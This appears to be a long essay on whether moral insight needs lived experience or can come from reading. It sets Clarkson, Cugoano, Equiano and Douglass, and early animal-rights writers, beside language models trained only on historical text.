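In 1787 Clarkson and eleven other men, most of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade. Clarkson went to Bristol and Liverpool to collect evidence, boarded slave ships, bought shackles and thumbscrews from a Liverpool shop, and looked for sailors willing to talk about the trade.

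He also copied muster rolls, which listed a ship's crew and what became of each man. The rolls showed that the slave trade was killing British seamen, though its defenders called it a nursery for them. Clarkson reports that three Bristol slave ships would lose more men in a given time than all the port's other vessels. He eventually traced what had happened to some twenty thousand sailors.

Another dispute concerned how Africans became captives. Clarkson heard of a sailor, whose name he didn't know, who had gone up the rivers with African slave raiders. He searched the ships in one naval port after another until he found the man, Isaac Parker, at Plymouth. Parker described hiding near a village by day and seizing people there at night.

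The campaign's best-known evidence was a diagram of the Liverpool slave ship *Brookes*. Campaigners in Plymouth first drew it, and the London committee enlarged it in 1789. It shows the decks from above, with human figures lying side by side in every available space. The measurements came from a naval officer the government had sent to Liverpool. A 1788 law limited the *Brookes* to 454 captives, but the ship had carried 609 on an earlier voyage. Clarkson thought the print made "an instantaneous impression of horror" on everyone who saw it.

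Clarkson had reached his moral conclusion two years before he went to Bristol, so none of this can have given it to him. The fieldwork provided evidence against factual defences of the trade, and it gave members of Parliament who cared little about Africans a reason to care about British crews. The diagram made the case more forceful by showing people what they had known only as a number.

A model trained on text cannot board a ship or search a port for a witness. If the wrongness of the slave trade had depended on a fact nobody had yet written down, such a model would have missed it, and so would Clarkson if he had stayed at his desk. But most of the people his evidence persuaded never boarded a slave ship either, and instead read the testimony and looked at the print.

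### Models that stop at a fixed date

The machine counterpart to Clarkson in 1785 would be a language model trained only on what people had written by a certain date. The AI researcher Owain Evans proposes building such models in a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, mainly to test forecasting and invention. Researchers could test whether a model trained on text up to 1989 can reinvent the web, or whether one trained on text up to 1600 can arrive at Newton's laws. They could also give a model hints towards a new idea and see whether it fills in the rest, or measure how much probability it assigns to the text that introduced the idea.

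The same methods would suit moral ideas. One could take a model trained only on text up to 1687, give it the premises of the Germantown protest, written the following year, and see whether it reached the conclusion. The main obstacle is the shortage of text. Evans says a strong model might need 50 trillion words, far more than survives from any early period. He suggests having a weaker model, trained only on clean old text, write variations on real documents to make up the difference.

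The best-known attempt so far is talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe it as the largest vintage model they know of. Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because American copyright has expired on works from before then.

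They then had to train talkie to hold a conversation without teaching it to behave like a modern chatbot. They began with questions and answers extracted from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they also used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers, and adjusted talkie towards the ones it rated higher. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on conversations between it and another current model, Claude Opus 4.6.

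Most of the published measurements concern knowledge and skill. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and calculated how probable the wording was according to the model. The wording was less probable for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. They also tested whether vintage models could learn to write computer programs from a few examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct programs were this simple. This is some evidence that a model can go slightly beyond its training text when given examples to follow.

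Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models from the University of Zurich. According to daily.dev, its makers trained it from scratch on 80 billion tokens of historical text, with cut-offs at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. One could ask every version the same moral question and see whether the answer changes as the record grows. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth claim in *History LLMs* that the models reproduce the "normative judgments" of their periods more reliably than a modern model told to play a historical role. Their article gives no figures for this and refers readers to the project's online repository.

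*ProgressGym* instead started with two sizes of Meta's modern Llama 3 model and trained each further on historical text, one century at a time from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, producing 18 models. It asked each model up to 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews, then reduced the answers to 19 numbers that represent the model's values.

One of the project's tests, PG-Predict, comes closer to testing for moral progress than anything in the talkie or Ranke work. An AI system receives preferences from one century after another and has to anticipate later ones. The score measures how closely the system's vector of 19 numbers matches the direction of each century model's vector. For each century, it takes the system's best match among that century and all later ones, and it adds up these matches. A system that most resembles the twenty-first century therefore gets credit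 for that match in every term, while one that most resembles the fourteenth gets it only in the first few.

*ProgressGym* compared systems that followed each century's preferences with systems that extended the trend into the future. With one common training method, the best trend-extending system scored 29.5 against 23.3 for the best follower. With another, following did slightly better, at 31.7 against 31.3. The paper rightly calls these results exploratory.

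Even a clear result would not have settled much about moral insight. The score rewards resemblance to later centuries, whether or not their values were better, so it measures how well a model predicts change. All 18 models also began as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text how the argument over slavery ended. Further training on old books doesn't remove this knowledge. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, trained a modern model further on period prose and found that human readers could still tell its output from genuine period prose. *ProgressGym* acknowledges that its century models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

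### What period models say about right and wrong

The only published measurement of talkie's moral views comes from Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026). *Time Machine Experiments* tested whether talking to a model trained only on old text would change people's belief that morals have declined. The belief did change, and participants thought less well of the people of a century ago after talking to the model. To run the experiment, the researchers needed to measure talkie's views on a set of moral questions.

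The researchers took twelve questions from long-running opinion surveys and turned each into an unfinished sentence, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support the household. Talkie completed each sentence 25 times with a one-word judgment, and the researchers generally used the side it took most often as its answer. They gave the same sentences to GPT-5.5, a current model. It often avoided taking a side, so they made it choose one.

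The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve subjects. Talkie's answers described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful", on the ground that racial differences are hostile to harmony, and the death penalty for murder as justifiable. Because the researchers chose contested subjects, we can infer little from this count about how far the models differ on morals in general, but it does suggest that talkie absorbed some shared errors from its sources.

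They also compared talkie with the oldest available polls on eight of the items. Its answers matched the majority view on five, and coin tosses would have matched four on average. The earliest of these polls date from the mid-1930s and others are decades later, so a mismatch doesn't show that talkie was wrong about its own period. It also doesn't show that talkie was ahead of its period, because talkie could equally be guessing or repeating a view from fifty years earlier.

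Other period models also repeat the prejudices of their sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918. One of them continued the opening phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" with the stock figure of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Another, given a neutral opening, produced a birth notice. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a Classical Chinese model with an 1840 cut-off reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

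The opening phrase matters a good deal, because "the Jewish question" was the language of people who thought Jews were a problem, so it leads a model towards what those people wrote. Peckard's question led Clarkson the other way. Asking a period model to continue a hostile newspaper column, or to fill in one word, is also a poor test of what it could conclude from an argument, because it gives the model no equivalent of the weeks Clarkson had to read and think.

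The conversations that followed the sentence task were more promising. Participants often pointed out to talkie that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups harshly. Quaker slaveholders were similarly inconsistent, professing the Golden Rule while owning people. A useful study would measure whether talkie can identify such a conflict without help, and whether it then gives up the prejudice or the principle. Yakura and colleagues used the conversations only to describe what people wanted to ask.

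As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model trained only on old text can reach a moral view that most people rejected when the text was written but later generations accepted.

### Why a result would be hard to read

If somebody ran the test and the model condemned a practice that its age approved of, people would first suspect that its training data included later text. Levine and colleagues tried to filter such text out, but talkie still has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in through modern introductions and footnotes in old books, or through wrong dates in library records. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses in the texts for their model, TypewriterLM.

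Direct questions may not reveal that later text has leaked into a model's training data. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, yet it answered no when asked whether such a war was coming, according to The Decoder's article on talkie's descriptions of 2026. Leaked moral attitudes would be even harder to find, because they are harder to date than a reference to the United Nations. The opinion that parents should not hit their children could come from 1890 or 1990.

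Post-training can introduce modern attitudes even if the original texts contain none. A modern judge may favor answers that sound fair-minded to modern readers, and Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their judge shaped talkie in anachronistic ways. Luo and colleagues were more careful, letting their model learn only from answers whose words, apart from small ones such as "the", came from a single passage of old text. Even so, a current model wrote the questions for their first set of examples.

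Surviving text is also a biased sample of what people thought. Yakura and colleagues note that it over-represents people who could read, write and get into print, and this bias shows in talkie's answers. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked talkie 70 times who it was. The personas it gave were overwhelmingly male and surprisingly often lived in London, and their occupations included physician, journalist and gentleman. When he asked it 100 times what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, cites Breen's work for the point that training on nineteenth-century text doesn't give a model a consistent place in time. This makes "ahead of its time" hard to define, because an opinion that was ordinary in 1925 would look visionary in a model that usually writes as if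 it were 1860.

The surviving record also has a less obvious bias in the other direction, toward dissent. Evans observes that what people preserve depends on what they care about. Later generations admired the abolitionists and had reason to collect and digitise their writings. Almost nobody in colonial Pennsylvania could have read the Germantown protest, but a collection of surviving text from before 1750 would now include it. A model trained on that collection could be exposed to more dissent than people of the period could have read.

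If the model failed the test, the most likely reason would be that it was not capable enough, so the failure would be little evidence of what a better reasoner could do with the same books. Luo and colleagues report that TypewriterLM scored 43 per cent and talkie 56 per cent on a set of easy school science questions, where guessing scores about 25 per cent. A modern model less than a third of talkie's size scored 77 per cent. Some of this gap reflects questions about things that nobody knew in 1930, but talkie also struggles with simple moral arguments. When Yakura and colleagues prompted it to continue a judgment with "because", it tended to repeat the judgment as the reason, and they had to change the wording to get anything else.

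The hardest problem is that the old text already includes dissenters. If talkie opposed the death penalty, it might only be repeating one of the many writers before 1930 who did. A sceptic could dismiss almost any success this way, but would then have to dismiss Clarkson's too, since he had read Benezet. Picking the better minority view out of many worse ones should count as an improvement for both Clarkson and talkie, or for neither.

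Researchers could try to remove the dissenters by training two models on the same eighteenth-century texts, leaving every attack on slavery out of one set, and asking both models Peckard's question. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page already offers a similar pair, talkie and a model of identical design trained on modern text, but removing an idea is harder than changing a date. Yakura and colleagues discuss a model that would continue from 1930 to 1950 without learning of the Second World War, and conclude that someone would have to construct its texts because nearly everything from the period mentions the war. The case against slavery would be similarly hard to remove, because slavery's defenders described their opponents' arguments in order to answer them, and a model could learn much of the case from those replies.

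## Enslaved and formerly enslaved writers

Thomas Clarkson learned about slavery mainly from books. Ottobah Cugoano had been a slave on a sugar plantation in Grenada before he published his own attack on slavery in London, a year after Clarkson's essay came out in English. The disanalogy reply is strongest with writers like Cugoano, because if suffering a wrong teaches people something about it that reading can't, former slaves should have known it.

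Enslaved and formerly enslaved writers also wrote down what they knew. Their books are long out of copyright and easy to find, so any large collection of English text is likely to include them. We therefore have to ask both what these writers knew and how much of it a reader can learn from their books.

### Cugoano's argument and where it came from

Almost everything known about Cugoano's early life comes from a few pages of his book, *Thoughts and Sentiments* (1787). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ottobah Cugoano* recounts that he came from a well-connected Fante family in what is now Ghana and was thirteen when kidnappers seized him while he was playing in the woods. He reached England in 1772 and became free soon afterwards. He worked as a servant to two artists, Richard and Maria Cosway, and helped found the Sons of Africa, a group of Black campaigners.

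Much of his case drew on material white readers already had. He borrowed from Anthony Benezet, whose book had persuaded Clarkson, and from Granville Sharp and John Wesley, the founder of Methodism. Like the Quaker John Woolman, he denied that the Bible marked Africans out for slavery as descendants of Ham or Cain. He quoted the verse in which God "hath made of one blood all the nations of men" and compared skin colour to a coat that a man throws off when he dies.

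Cugoano applied the ordinary law of theft to the natural-rights idea that everyone is born with a claim to liberty. He argued that taking away someone's liberty is robbery, so a planter who buys a slave is buying stolen goods. The Germantown Quakers had made a similar argument in 1688. Cugoano went further by drawing on English law, which required people who knowingly held stolen property to return it and could punish them. If planters were in that position, the country owed them no compensation for freeing their slaves.

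Cugoano could answer from his own life the defence that slaves were prisoners of war or children sold by their parents, since he had been neither. He could also describe the ranks, loyalties and strong families of the society he came from. Topete (2025) points out in *Cugoano on Redressing Slavery* that even Clarkson thought Africans were mostly "in a savage state". Cugoano replied that the poor among his own people never went hungry except in a general disaster, and that liberty is of little use to people who may starve. The Stanford entry finds no earlier white abolitionist who claimed that people in Guinea, as Cugoano called the region, understood natural liberty better than the British did.

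Cugoano had grown up with another body of moral opinion by which he could judge Britain, a source of insight distinct from both suffering and inference from British principles. (He left at thirteen, and one scholar, Adam Dahl, thinks the picture is romanticised.) Somebody who knows the moral opinions of two societies can use each to find mistakes in the other, whereas the circularity objection tends to treat "existing moral opinion" as a single thing. In principle, a model trained on text from many societies can do this too. It would have been much harder for a model trained on the English books of 1786, because most of what they contained about West Africa came from European traders.

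### Whether Cugoano asked for more

Clarkson's London committee campaigned only against the slave trade. He expected that ending the trade would give masters good reason to free their slaves over time, without any law requiring it. Cugoano wanted the law to abolish slavery itself and to give legal rights to all labourers of African descent. According to a book review in the Morning Star, he also called for a naval blockade of West Africa and punishment for slave owners, and thought slaves had a duty to escape. He blamed the King, Parliament and the Church of England, whom white abolitionists usually avoided accusing, and held that any Briton who knew of slavery and did not speak against it shared the guilt.

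Cugoano's demands went further than the campaign's, but some white contemporaries shared parts of his programme. Sharp objected to the committee's narrow aim in 1787, and American Quakers had already forbidden their members to hold slaves. Topete notes that Clarkson's 1786 essay defended the right of slaves to resist. The combination seems to be Cugoano's own, but it isn't clear that someone had to have been a slave to think of any one of the demands.

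The comparison between Cugoano and Clarkson is still instructive, because they wrote at about the same time and both relied on Benezet. In 1815, eight years after Britain abolished its slave trade, Clarkson wrote of the "melancholy lesson" that slavery in the colonies would not end without legislation. Slaves were still treated as cruelly as before, and in a letter of 1830 he attributed this to the effect of unlimited power on the human mind. Cugoano, who had lived under such masters at thirteen, probably needed less convincing. But Clarkson's late lesson was about how slaveholders behave, and he could have found support for it in 1787 in Cugoano's book.

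### Equiano and Douglass

Olaudah Equiano, another member of the Sons of Africa, bought his freedom in 1766 and published his autobiography, *The Interesting Narrative*, in 1789. London Museum's *Ottobah Cugoano* states that he helped Cugoano with his book. In 1783 Equiano told Sharp about the *Zong*, a slave ship whose crew threw more than 130 captives into the sea and whose owners then claimed on their insurance.

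Equiano's arguments would have been familiar to any Quaker. Describing a sale that separated brothers, he asks "nominal Christians" whether they learned this from a God who told them to do as they would be done by. He writes that slavery violates the "first natural right of mankind", equality and independence. He also argues that Britain would earn more by selling manufactured goods to Africans than by buying Africans. Drawing on his own experience, he says that masters who call their slaves dishonest have set them an example of fraud and cruelty and forced them to live in a state of war.

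Equiano's life complicates the idea that experience was the source of his insight. About ten years after buying his freedom, he helped an employer set up a plantation in Central America and went aboard a slave ship to choose the workers. He reports that he treated them kindly, and he does not present the episode as shameful. He had been a slave for years and knew how people described the Atlantic crossing, but he did not publicly oppose the whole system until later.

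The other complication is Equiano's birthplace. The *Narrative* describes a childhood in Africa and a terrifying voyage to the Caribbean. The literary scholar Vincent Carretta found a baptismal record and a navy muster roll that list Equiano as born in South Carolina. Historians still dispute this, and Equiano may have had reasons to give a false birthplace for those records. But if the records are right, he pieced together one of the most influential descriptions of the crossing from what others told him and what he had read, and readers at the time could not tell it from a firsthand account.

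Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838 and became the best-known Black abolitionist in the United States. In his *Narrative* of 1845 he gives much credit to a schoolbook, *The Columbian Orator*, which he got at about twelve. It contained a dialogue in which a slave argues so well that his master frees him, and a speech in favour of Catholic emancipation. Douglass says these gave words to thoughts he had been unable to express. He already hated being a slave, and after reading the book he could also say what was wrong with slavery in general.

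Douglass also thought that being inside slavery had kept him from understanding some of its meaning. He writes that as a slave he did not understand the songs other slaves sang, because he was "within the circle", and that he only later grasped how much grief was in them.

White colleagues mostly wanted Douglass for his experience. In his second autobiography (1855), he recalls one of them telling him to supply the facts and leave the philosophy to them. He found that narrating wrongs wasn't enough and wanted to denounce them. His 1852 Fourth of July speech uses the Bible and the Declaration of Independence to accuse Americans of failing by their own standards. But he refuses to argue that a man is entitled to liberty, since his audience had already declared it. He says every man alive knows that slavery is wrong for *him*.

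### Anderson on bias and contention

If Douglass's audience already accepted the premises, why did argument achieve so little? The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives the most developed answer in her 2014 lecture, *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*, and her 2015 address, *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices*.

She starts from the claim that unaccountable power distorts moral judgment. People who can enforce whatever they want find it hard to distinguish what they want from what is right, an idea she takes from the American philosopher John Dewey. They bend the facts or principles until their duties become easy, usually without noticing.

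She then argues that the standard methods of moral philosophy did little to correct this in slaveholders. White abolitionists appealed to abstract principles such as the Golden Rule and human equality before God, but slaveholders accepted those principles and disputed how they applied. Asking a slaveholder to imagine changing places with his slave also failed, because he could answer that people suited to slavery would not mind it. Philosophers also recommend adjusting principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together, but the two sides shared so many authoritarian, biblical and racist premises that this method did not clearly favour the abolitionists.

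Anderson thinks the abolitionists' own reasoning had the same bias. Her main example is the French philosopher Condorcet, who condemned slavery as a violation of human rights but wanted emancipation to take decades. He imagined that people freed at once would form vengeful mobs and that the colonies would collapse. Yet he also defended women's rights, and Anderson points out in *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast interview, that he wanted women to have theirs immediately.

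In her view, the bias was corrected by contention, meaning practical resistance by the people the rules oppressed, along with their demands. Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, describes two ways it works. Resistance makes it harder for the powerful to go on as before, so they have to listen. It also gives them information they would otherwise ignore. In the French Caribbean and the American South, slaves ran away, broke tools and defended themselves, and officials responded by granting them Saturday afternoons off or a right to complain about abuse. When Black men fought in wars, it became harder to claim that Black people were unfit for freedom.

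Her simplest evidence concerns southern slaveholders' repeated claim in print that slaves were happier than northern wage workers. She observes that a steady stream of slaves escaped north, but no such stream of free workers went south to ask for masters. Cugoano had earlier responded to the British version of this claim, made by James Tobin, a defender of slavery. Cugoano said that it was false, and that if it were true, it would be a reason to help the British poor.

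Black abolitionists also corrected white campaigners, who tended to see the wrong of slavery in its cruelty and to think they owed slaves pity and protection. Black abolitionists replied that they wanted legal and political rights. The disagreement continued after emancipation, when freed people refused to work long hours for planters. White observers took this as laziness, although the freed people were growing their own food and recovering from injuries. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, and concludes that freed people won more freedom by contesting the terms of their work than many white abolitionists' principles would have given them.

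Anderson's argument rests on the view that principles of right and wrong are ones that everybody could accept together. On that view, a slave who runs away supplies direct evidence about whether slavery is wrong, because he shows that he does not accept it. Someone who thinks moral truth is independent of what people accept can still use the evidence, but only as a sign of how much slaves suffered and what they wanted.

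Her account also offers an answer to the recognition version of the circularity objection. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes judging a moral change by the process that produced it, to avoid assuming that the outcome was right. She compares correcting bias to double-blinding a medical trial, which makes the result more trustworthy without proving it true. One could similarly ask whether the way a model reached its moral claims had removed a known bias.

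### Objections to Anderson

Tam, a philosopher who accepts that power biases people, argues that the British campaign against the slave trade does not fit the theory. Enslaved people in the colonies did not take part directly or as equals. Most of the people who signed the petitions and gave up sugar were white, and Cugoano and Equiano belonged to a small minority. Tam also argues that the British public had long known slavery was wrong, but a shared idea of national honour built on commerce kept people from acting. Campaigners succeeded by giving them a different idea of what Britain should be proud of.

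Tam's first point is strong for the years 1787 to 1807, though resistance in the colonies had influenced some white campaigners. The claim about public knowledge seems overstated. Tam reports that defenders of the trade avoided moral argument and talked about the economy. That may be true of Parliament, but Tobin had argued in print that slaves were well off, and Cugoano thought it necessary to refute the claim that nature had designed Africans for slavery. If Tam is right, however, the British case supports the disanalogy reply even less, because people failed to act on what they already knew.

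The historian Christopher Brown raises a different difficulty. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast, slaves rebelled in many civilisations, but no lasting moral campaign against slavery arose anywhere until eighteenth-century Britain. Contention by the oppressed was therefore not enough to produce moral change, and something else must have been needed, perhaps including the arguments Anderson thinks weak. The Pennsylvania Quakers' slow turn against slaveholding, after decades of mostly white argument from shared principles, also suggests that arguing from the Golden Rule had some effect.

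When resistance forces the powerful to respond, they may not learn that they were wrong. A governor who grants a free afternoon to stop enslaved people from running away may have learned only that they run away. Southern slaveholders also engaged in contention when they went to war, and nobody thinks this was evidence that slavery was right. Anderson can reply that she means contention by the oppressed, but then we need to know who is oppressed before we can use her method, and people often disagreed about exactly that.

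None of this refutes her more modest claim that white abolitionists working alone made predictable mistakes, and that Black people corrected some of them. Condorcet's timetable and the misreading of freed people's farming are good evidence for it.

### What survives being written down

The victims of a wrong may be better placed than others in three ways: they know facts about it, they grasp how bad it is, and they can make other people answer for it. These advantages carry over into writing to very different degrees.

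The written record preserves facts well. A reader can learn about Cugoano's kidnapping, Equiano's report of the *Zong* and the direction in which people fled without having been there. Slaveholders recorded some of the evidence themselves. In *American Slavery As It Is* (1839), the abolitionist Theodore Weld and his collaborators, Angelina and Sarah Grimké, used advertisements from southern newspapers that identified runaways by their scars and brands. The main loss is what nobody recorded. Slave ships took more than twelve million people from Africa, very few of whom left any account.

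Texts convey the severity of the wrong less completely. This matters because someone who thinks slavery is a moderate evil may well accept Condorcet's timetable. The philosopher Laurence Thomas, in *Moral Deference* (1992), argues that people outside an oppressed group cannot grasp its members' experience by imagining themselves in their place, however carefully they try. He may be right about what the experience is like, but a text can convey how bad it is by reporting what people would do to escape it. Cugoano writes that captives on his ship came to think "death was more preferable than life" and planned to destroy the vessel with themselves aboard. A reader who has never felt anything like this can still infer that decades more of slavery would be intolerable. Whether a being that feels nothing could grasp suffering in some fuller sense is a separate question.

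The power to make others respond hardly carries over into text. A slaveholder could ignore Cugoano's book more easily than a strike or an escape. As Douglass said in 1857, "Power concedes nothing without a demand." A model that reads about a boycott isn't under the pressure that a boycott puts on its targets. That pressure is the best candidate for something that social conflict gave people and text cannot give a model.

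It matters less for insight than it seems to, though, since slaveholders had to be forced to listen mainly because of what they stood to lose. A model has no such stake, but if it has absorbed the slaveholders' excuses, it still needs correcting. Users who object to its answers can do some of the correcting, and so can the people who rate those answers in post-training. If none of those people belong to the group that a practice harms, the pressure Anderson describes will be missing, and the model may, like Condorcet, sympathize with the victims but be wrong about how long they should wait.

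### Taking the victims' word for it

Even when a narrative conveys that something is wrong, many philosophers find something unsatisfactory about accepting this on another person's word. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills distinguishes moral knowledge from moral understanding. Her example is Eleanor, who enjoys meat, hears from a trustworthy friend that eating it is wrong, and believes the friend without thinking further. Hills allows that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor doesn't understand why, and Hills thinks we should usually aim to understand.

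Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. People who understand why something is wrong can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also get from the reasons to the conclusion unaided, both in that case and in similar ones. Without these abilities, Eleanor can't justify her diet to anyone else, and she won't know what to think about a new case that her friend hasn't discussed. Hills also holds that a person who acts rightly only on someone's say-so gets less moral credit, because the reasons that make the act right are not the reasons she acts on.

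Most of what the narratives offer escapes this criticism. Cugoano asks readers to take his word that men seized him in the woods, which is ordinary factual testimony, but not that slavery is wrong. For that he gives an argument they can follow and reuse. Douglass's accusation of inconsistency works the same way. A reader who follows either argument can gain understanding in Hills's sense, and none of the abilities she lists requires having suffered the wrong.

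Some of it does call for trust. When Black abolitionists said that pity was the wrong response, sympathetic white readers often could not see the problem. Karen Jones, in *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999), defends relying on testimony in such cases. She describes Peter, a young man in a shared house who wants to avoid sexism but is bad at spotting it. When the women in the house find a would-be housemate sexist, Peter often can't see why. Jones argues that he can reasonably accept their judgment because he has good reason to think they are better at spotting sexism than he is. If he insisted on seeing it for himself, his conclusions would still depend on his own biased judgment.

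Jones's defence of deference seems right about Peter, and it also applies to Condorcet, who would have done better to ask slaves how long they were willing to wait. Deference requires some way of telling whom to trust. Peter can watch how the women's judgments turn out over time. A reader of old books has less evidence, but can check the narratives against one another and against documents that slaveholders wrote for other purposes. Understanding can also follow deference, as when a reader first accepts that pity is insulting and later works out why.

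### Readers who were never slaves

White readers are the fairest comparison for a language model, since they too had the narratives but had never been enslaved. John Wesley had seen slavery in South Carolina in the 1730s and published nothing against it. In 1772 he read a Quaker's book on the slave trade, evidently Benezet's, and two years later he published his own attack. In February 1791, a few days before his death, he wrote to William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, about a tract by "a poor African", almost certainly Equiano's *Narrative*. Wesley had opposed slavery for almost twenty years by then, but he was still learning about it from a man who had lived under it, and was struck to read that colonial courts would not accept a Black person's oath against a white person's.

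It is hard to say how many readers the narratives persuaded to oppose slavery. Equiano sold his book by subscription, and his subscribers included Clarkson and Sharp, who already opposed it. But the narratives clearly added to what sympathetic readers knew. Readers did not need to have suffered slavery to condemn it, and Wesley changed his mind after reading a book by a man who had never been enslaved either.

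Most of Cugoano's readers took only part of his text seriously. The full demand for equal rights and his argument against compensating slave owners had been in print since 1787. Yet when Parliament abolished slavery in the British colonies in 1833, it compensated the owners and made most of the slaves go on working for them as "apprentices".

A model could fail in the same way. Cugoano's one book is a tiny part of any collection that also holds the parliamentary debates and the planters' pamphlets, and a system that adopts the majority view would learn more from them than from him. To do better, it would have to take into account that he was in a position to know things the politicians and planters did not, and that they had money at stake. It can learn both facts from the texts. But it needs testimony that has already been written, and a model trained in 1786 could have been trained on Benezet's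 work but not on Cugoano's book, which was published in 1787.

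## Early advocates for animals, and what language models say about animals

Ottobah Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano could tell readers what slavery had done to them, but the first people to argue that humans wrong animals had no such testimony from the victims. Animals also can't petition or go on strike. In *A Utilitarian View*, a passage from a book he published in 1789, Jeremy Bentham blames their legal position on this weakness. He thought that people made laws out of fear of one another, and that animals had fewer ways of making anyone afraid.

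People can recognise a wrong even when its victims have not described it or fought back, as those who first spoke up for animals did. Four of these advocates, writing in England between 1776 and 1892, explained their reasons in enough detail to show what they relied on.

### Primatt and Bentham on pain

Humphry Primatt, a retired Church of England clergyman, published *A Dissertation on the Duty of Mercy and Sin of Cruelty to Brute Animals* in 1776. The *17th to 19th Century British Animal Welfare Theology Reader*, from CEFAW, a project on Christian ethics and farmed animals, includes an abridged version and describes the book as one of the first English works devoted to attacking cruelty to animals.

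Primatt started from a belief few of his readers would have questioned, that God made every creature as it ought to be. It follows that nobody deserves credit or blame for the body or mind he was born with. He applied this to people first. A white man's colour gives him no right to enslave a black man, and a tall man has no right to trample on a dwarf. A beast did not choose to lack human mental powers either, so nobody has a right to torment it for lacking them.

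He also had to show that torment matters to an animal. "Pain is pain, whether it be inflicted on man or on beast," he wrote, and he argued that beasts feel it because they have nerves and sense organs like ours, and because their cries are as strong a sign of pain as the groans of a person whose language we don't understand. The comparison with a foreigner is a good answer to the lack of testimony, since we can understand a scream without a translator. But we learn less from a scream than from Cugoano's book, because we learn only that something hurts, not what the animal would choose if it could.

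Primatt then extended the Golden Rule to horses, arguing that a man should treat his horse as he would want his master to treat him if he were the horse. He expected readers to object that this was fanciful because a man could never be a horse. He replied that applying the rule always requires imagining what is not the case, as when a rich man considers how he would want others to treat him if he were poor.

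Primatt's conclusion was narrower than his argument. He defined cruelty as inflicting pain on a creature that has done no wrong when "no good end can possibly be answered by it", so pain that served some human purpose might not count as cruelty. He also kept the traditional scale of beings with man at the top.

Bentham judged laws and actions by their effect on happiness, so he needed only the premise that suffering is bad. He too began with slavery, writing that the French had already discovered that black skin is no reason to leave a human being at the mercy of a tormentor. He thought people might one day see that an animal's hairy skin, tail or number of legs is no better reason to leave it to the same fate. He then considered whether reason or speech could justify treating animals differently. He argued that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby, and that even if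 it were not, the question that mattered was "Can they suffer?"

The same passage defends eating meat. When we eat animals, Bentham says, "we are the better for it, and they are never the worse", because they don't spend their lives dreading death and a butcher can kill them less painfully than nature would. But the baby in his own example, who is less rational than a horse, presumably doesn't dread death either, so the first reason would seem to allow people to kill babies painlessly. The second reason is a factual claim about farming and slaughter, so a reader who accepted Bentham's principle could reject his conclusion just by learning that an animal's life or death was worse than he supposed.

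### Gompertz and Salt go further

Lewis Gompertz, an inventor, helped found the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in 1824. He contested the right to slaughter animals and the right to use them for human needs. His *Moral inquiries*, also published in 1824, notes that Primatt had not contested either.

He began with anatomy, noting that people and many other animals have hearts that pump blood, nerves that connect to a brain, and similar digestive organs. "Two pieces of similar mechanism always produce the same effects," he argued, so similar bodies should have similar sensations. He then set out moral axioms that cover humans and other animals. Under one, the importance of an action depends on how much pleasure or pain it causes or prevents. Under another, an animal should not serve another's will unless the animal serving benefits or justice requires it.

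Gompertz argues against killing for food in a dialogue between Y, who defends the practice, and Z, who speaks for Gompertz. Z mostly argues that Y's reasons prove too much. When Y says that meat is nourishing, Z answers that human flesh is too. When Y says that human lives matter more, Z answers that a young man could then kill an old one to save himself, because he can expect to live longer. Y also fears that animals would overrun the world if nobody ate them, but Z points out that farmers take great trouble to breed them.

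Z grants that people need meat to be healthy but still thinks killing for it is wrong, because a thief's gains don't justify theft either. So Gompertz did not reach his conclusion because it suited him. He was inclined to think that even a starving man should not kill an animal, though he presented this as his opinion, not as something he had proved. According to the charity Animal Ethics, in its introduction to the 2024 edition, he was what we would now call a vegan. The Society forced him out in 1832, mainly because some members supported uses of animals that he condemned.

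In *Moral inquiries*, Gompertz also suggested that every animal has an indestructible "identical self" and that the supply of these selves may be limited, so that births would stop when they ran out. This theory, which almost nobody would now accept, was part of his answer to the fear of overpopulation. If the recognition version of the circularity objection is right, readers should have trouble with a book like this, which puts an idea that many people now admire beside an eccentric one. But the dialogue doesn't depend on the theory, so a reader could reject it, keep Z's simpler point about breeding, and judge the rest of the argument on its merits.

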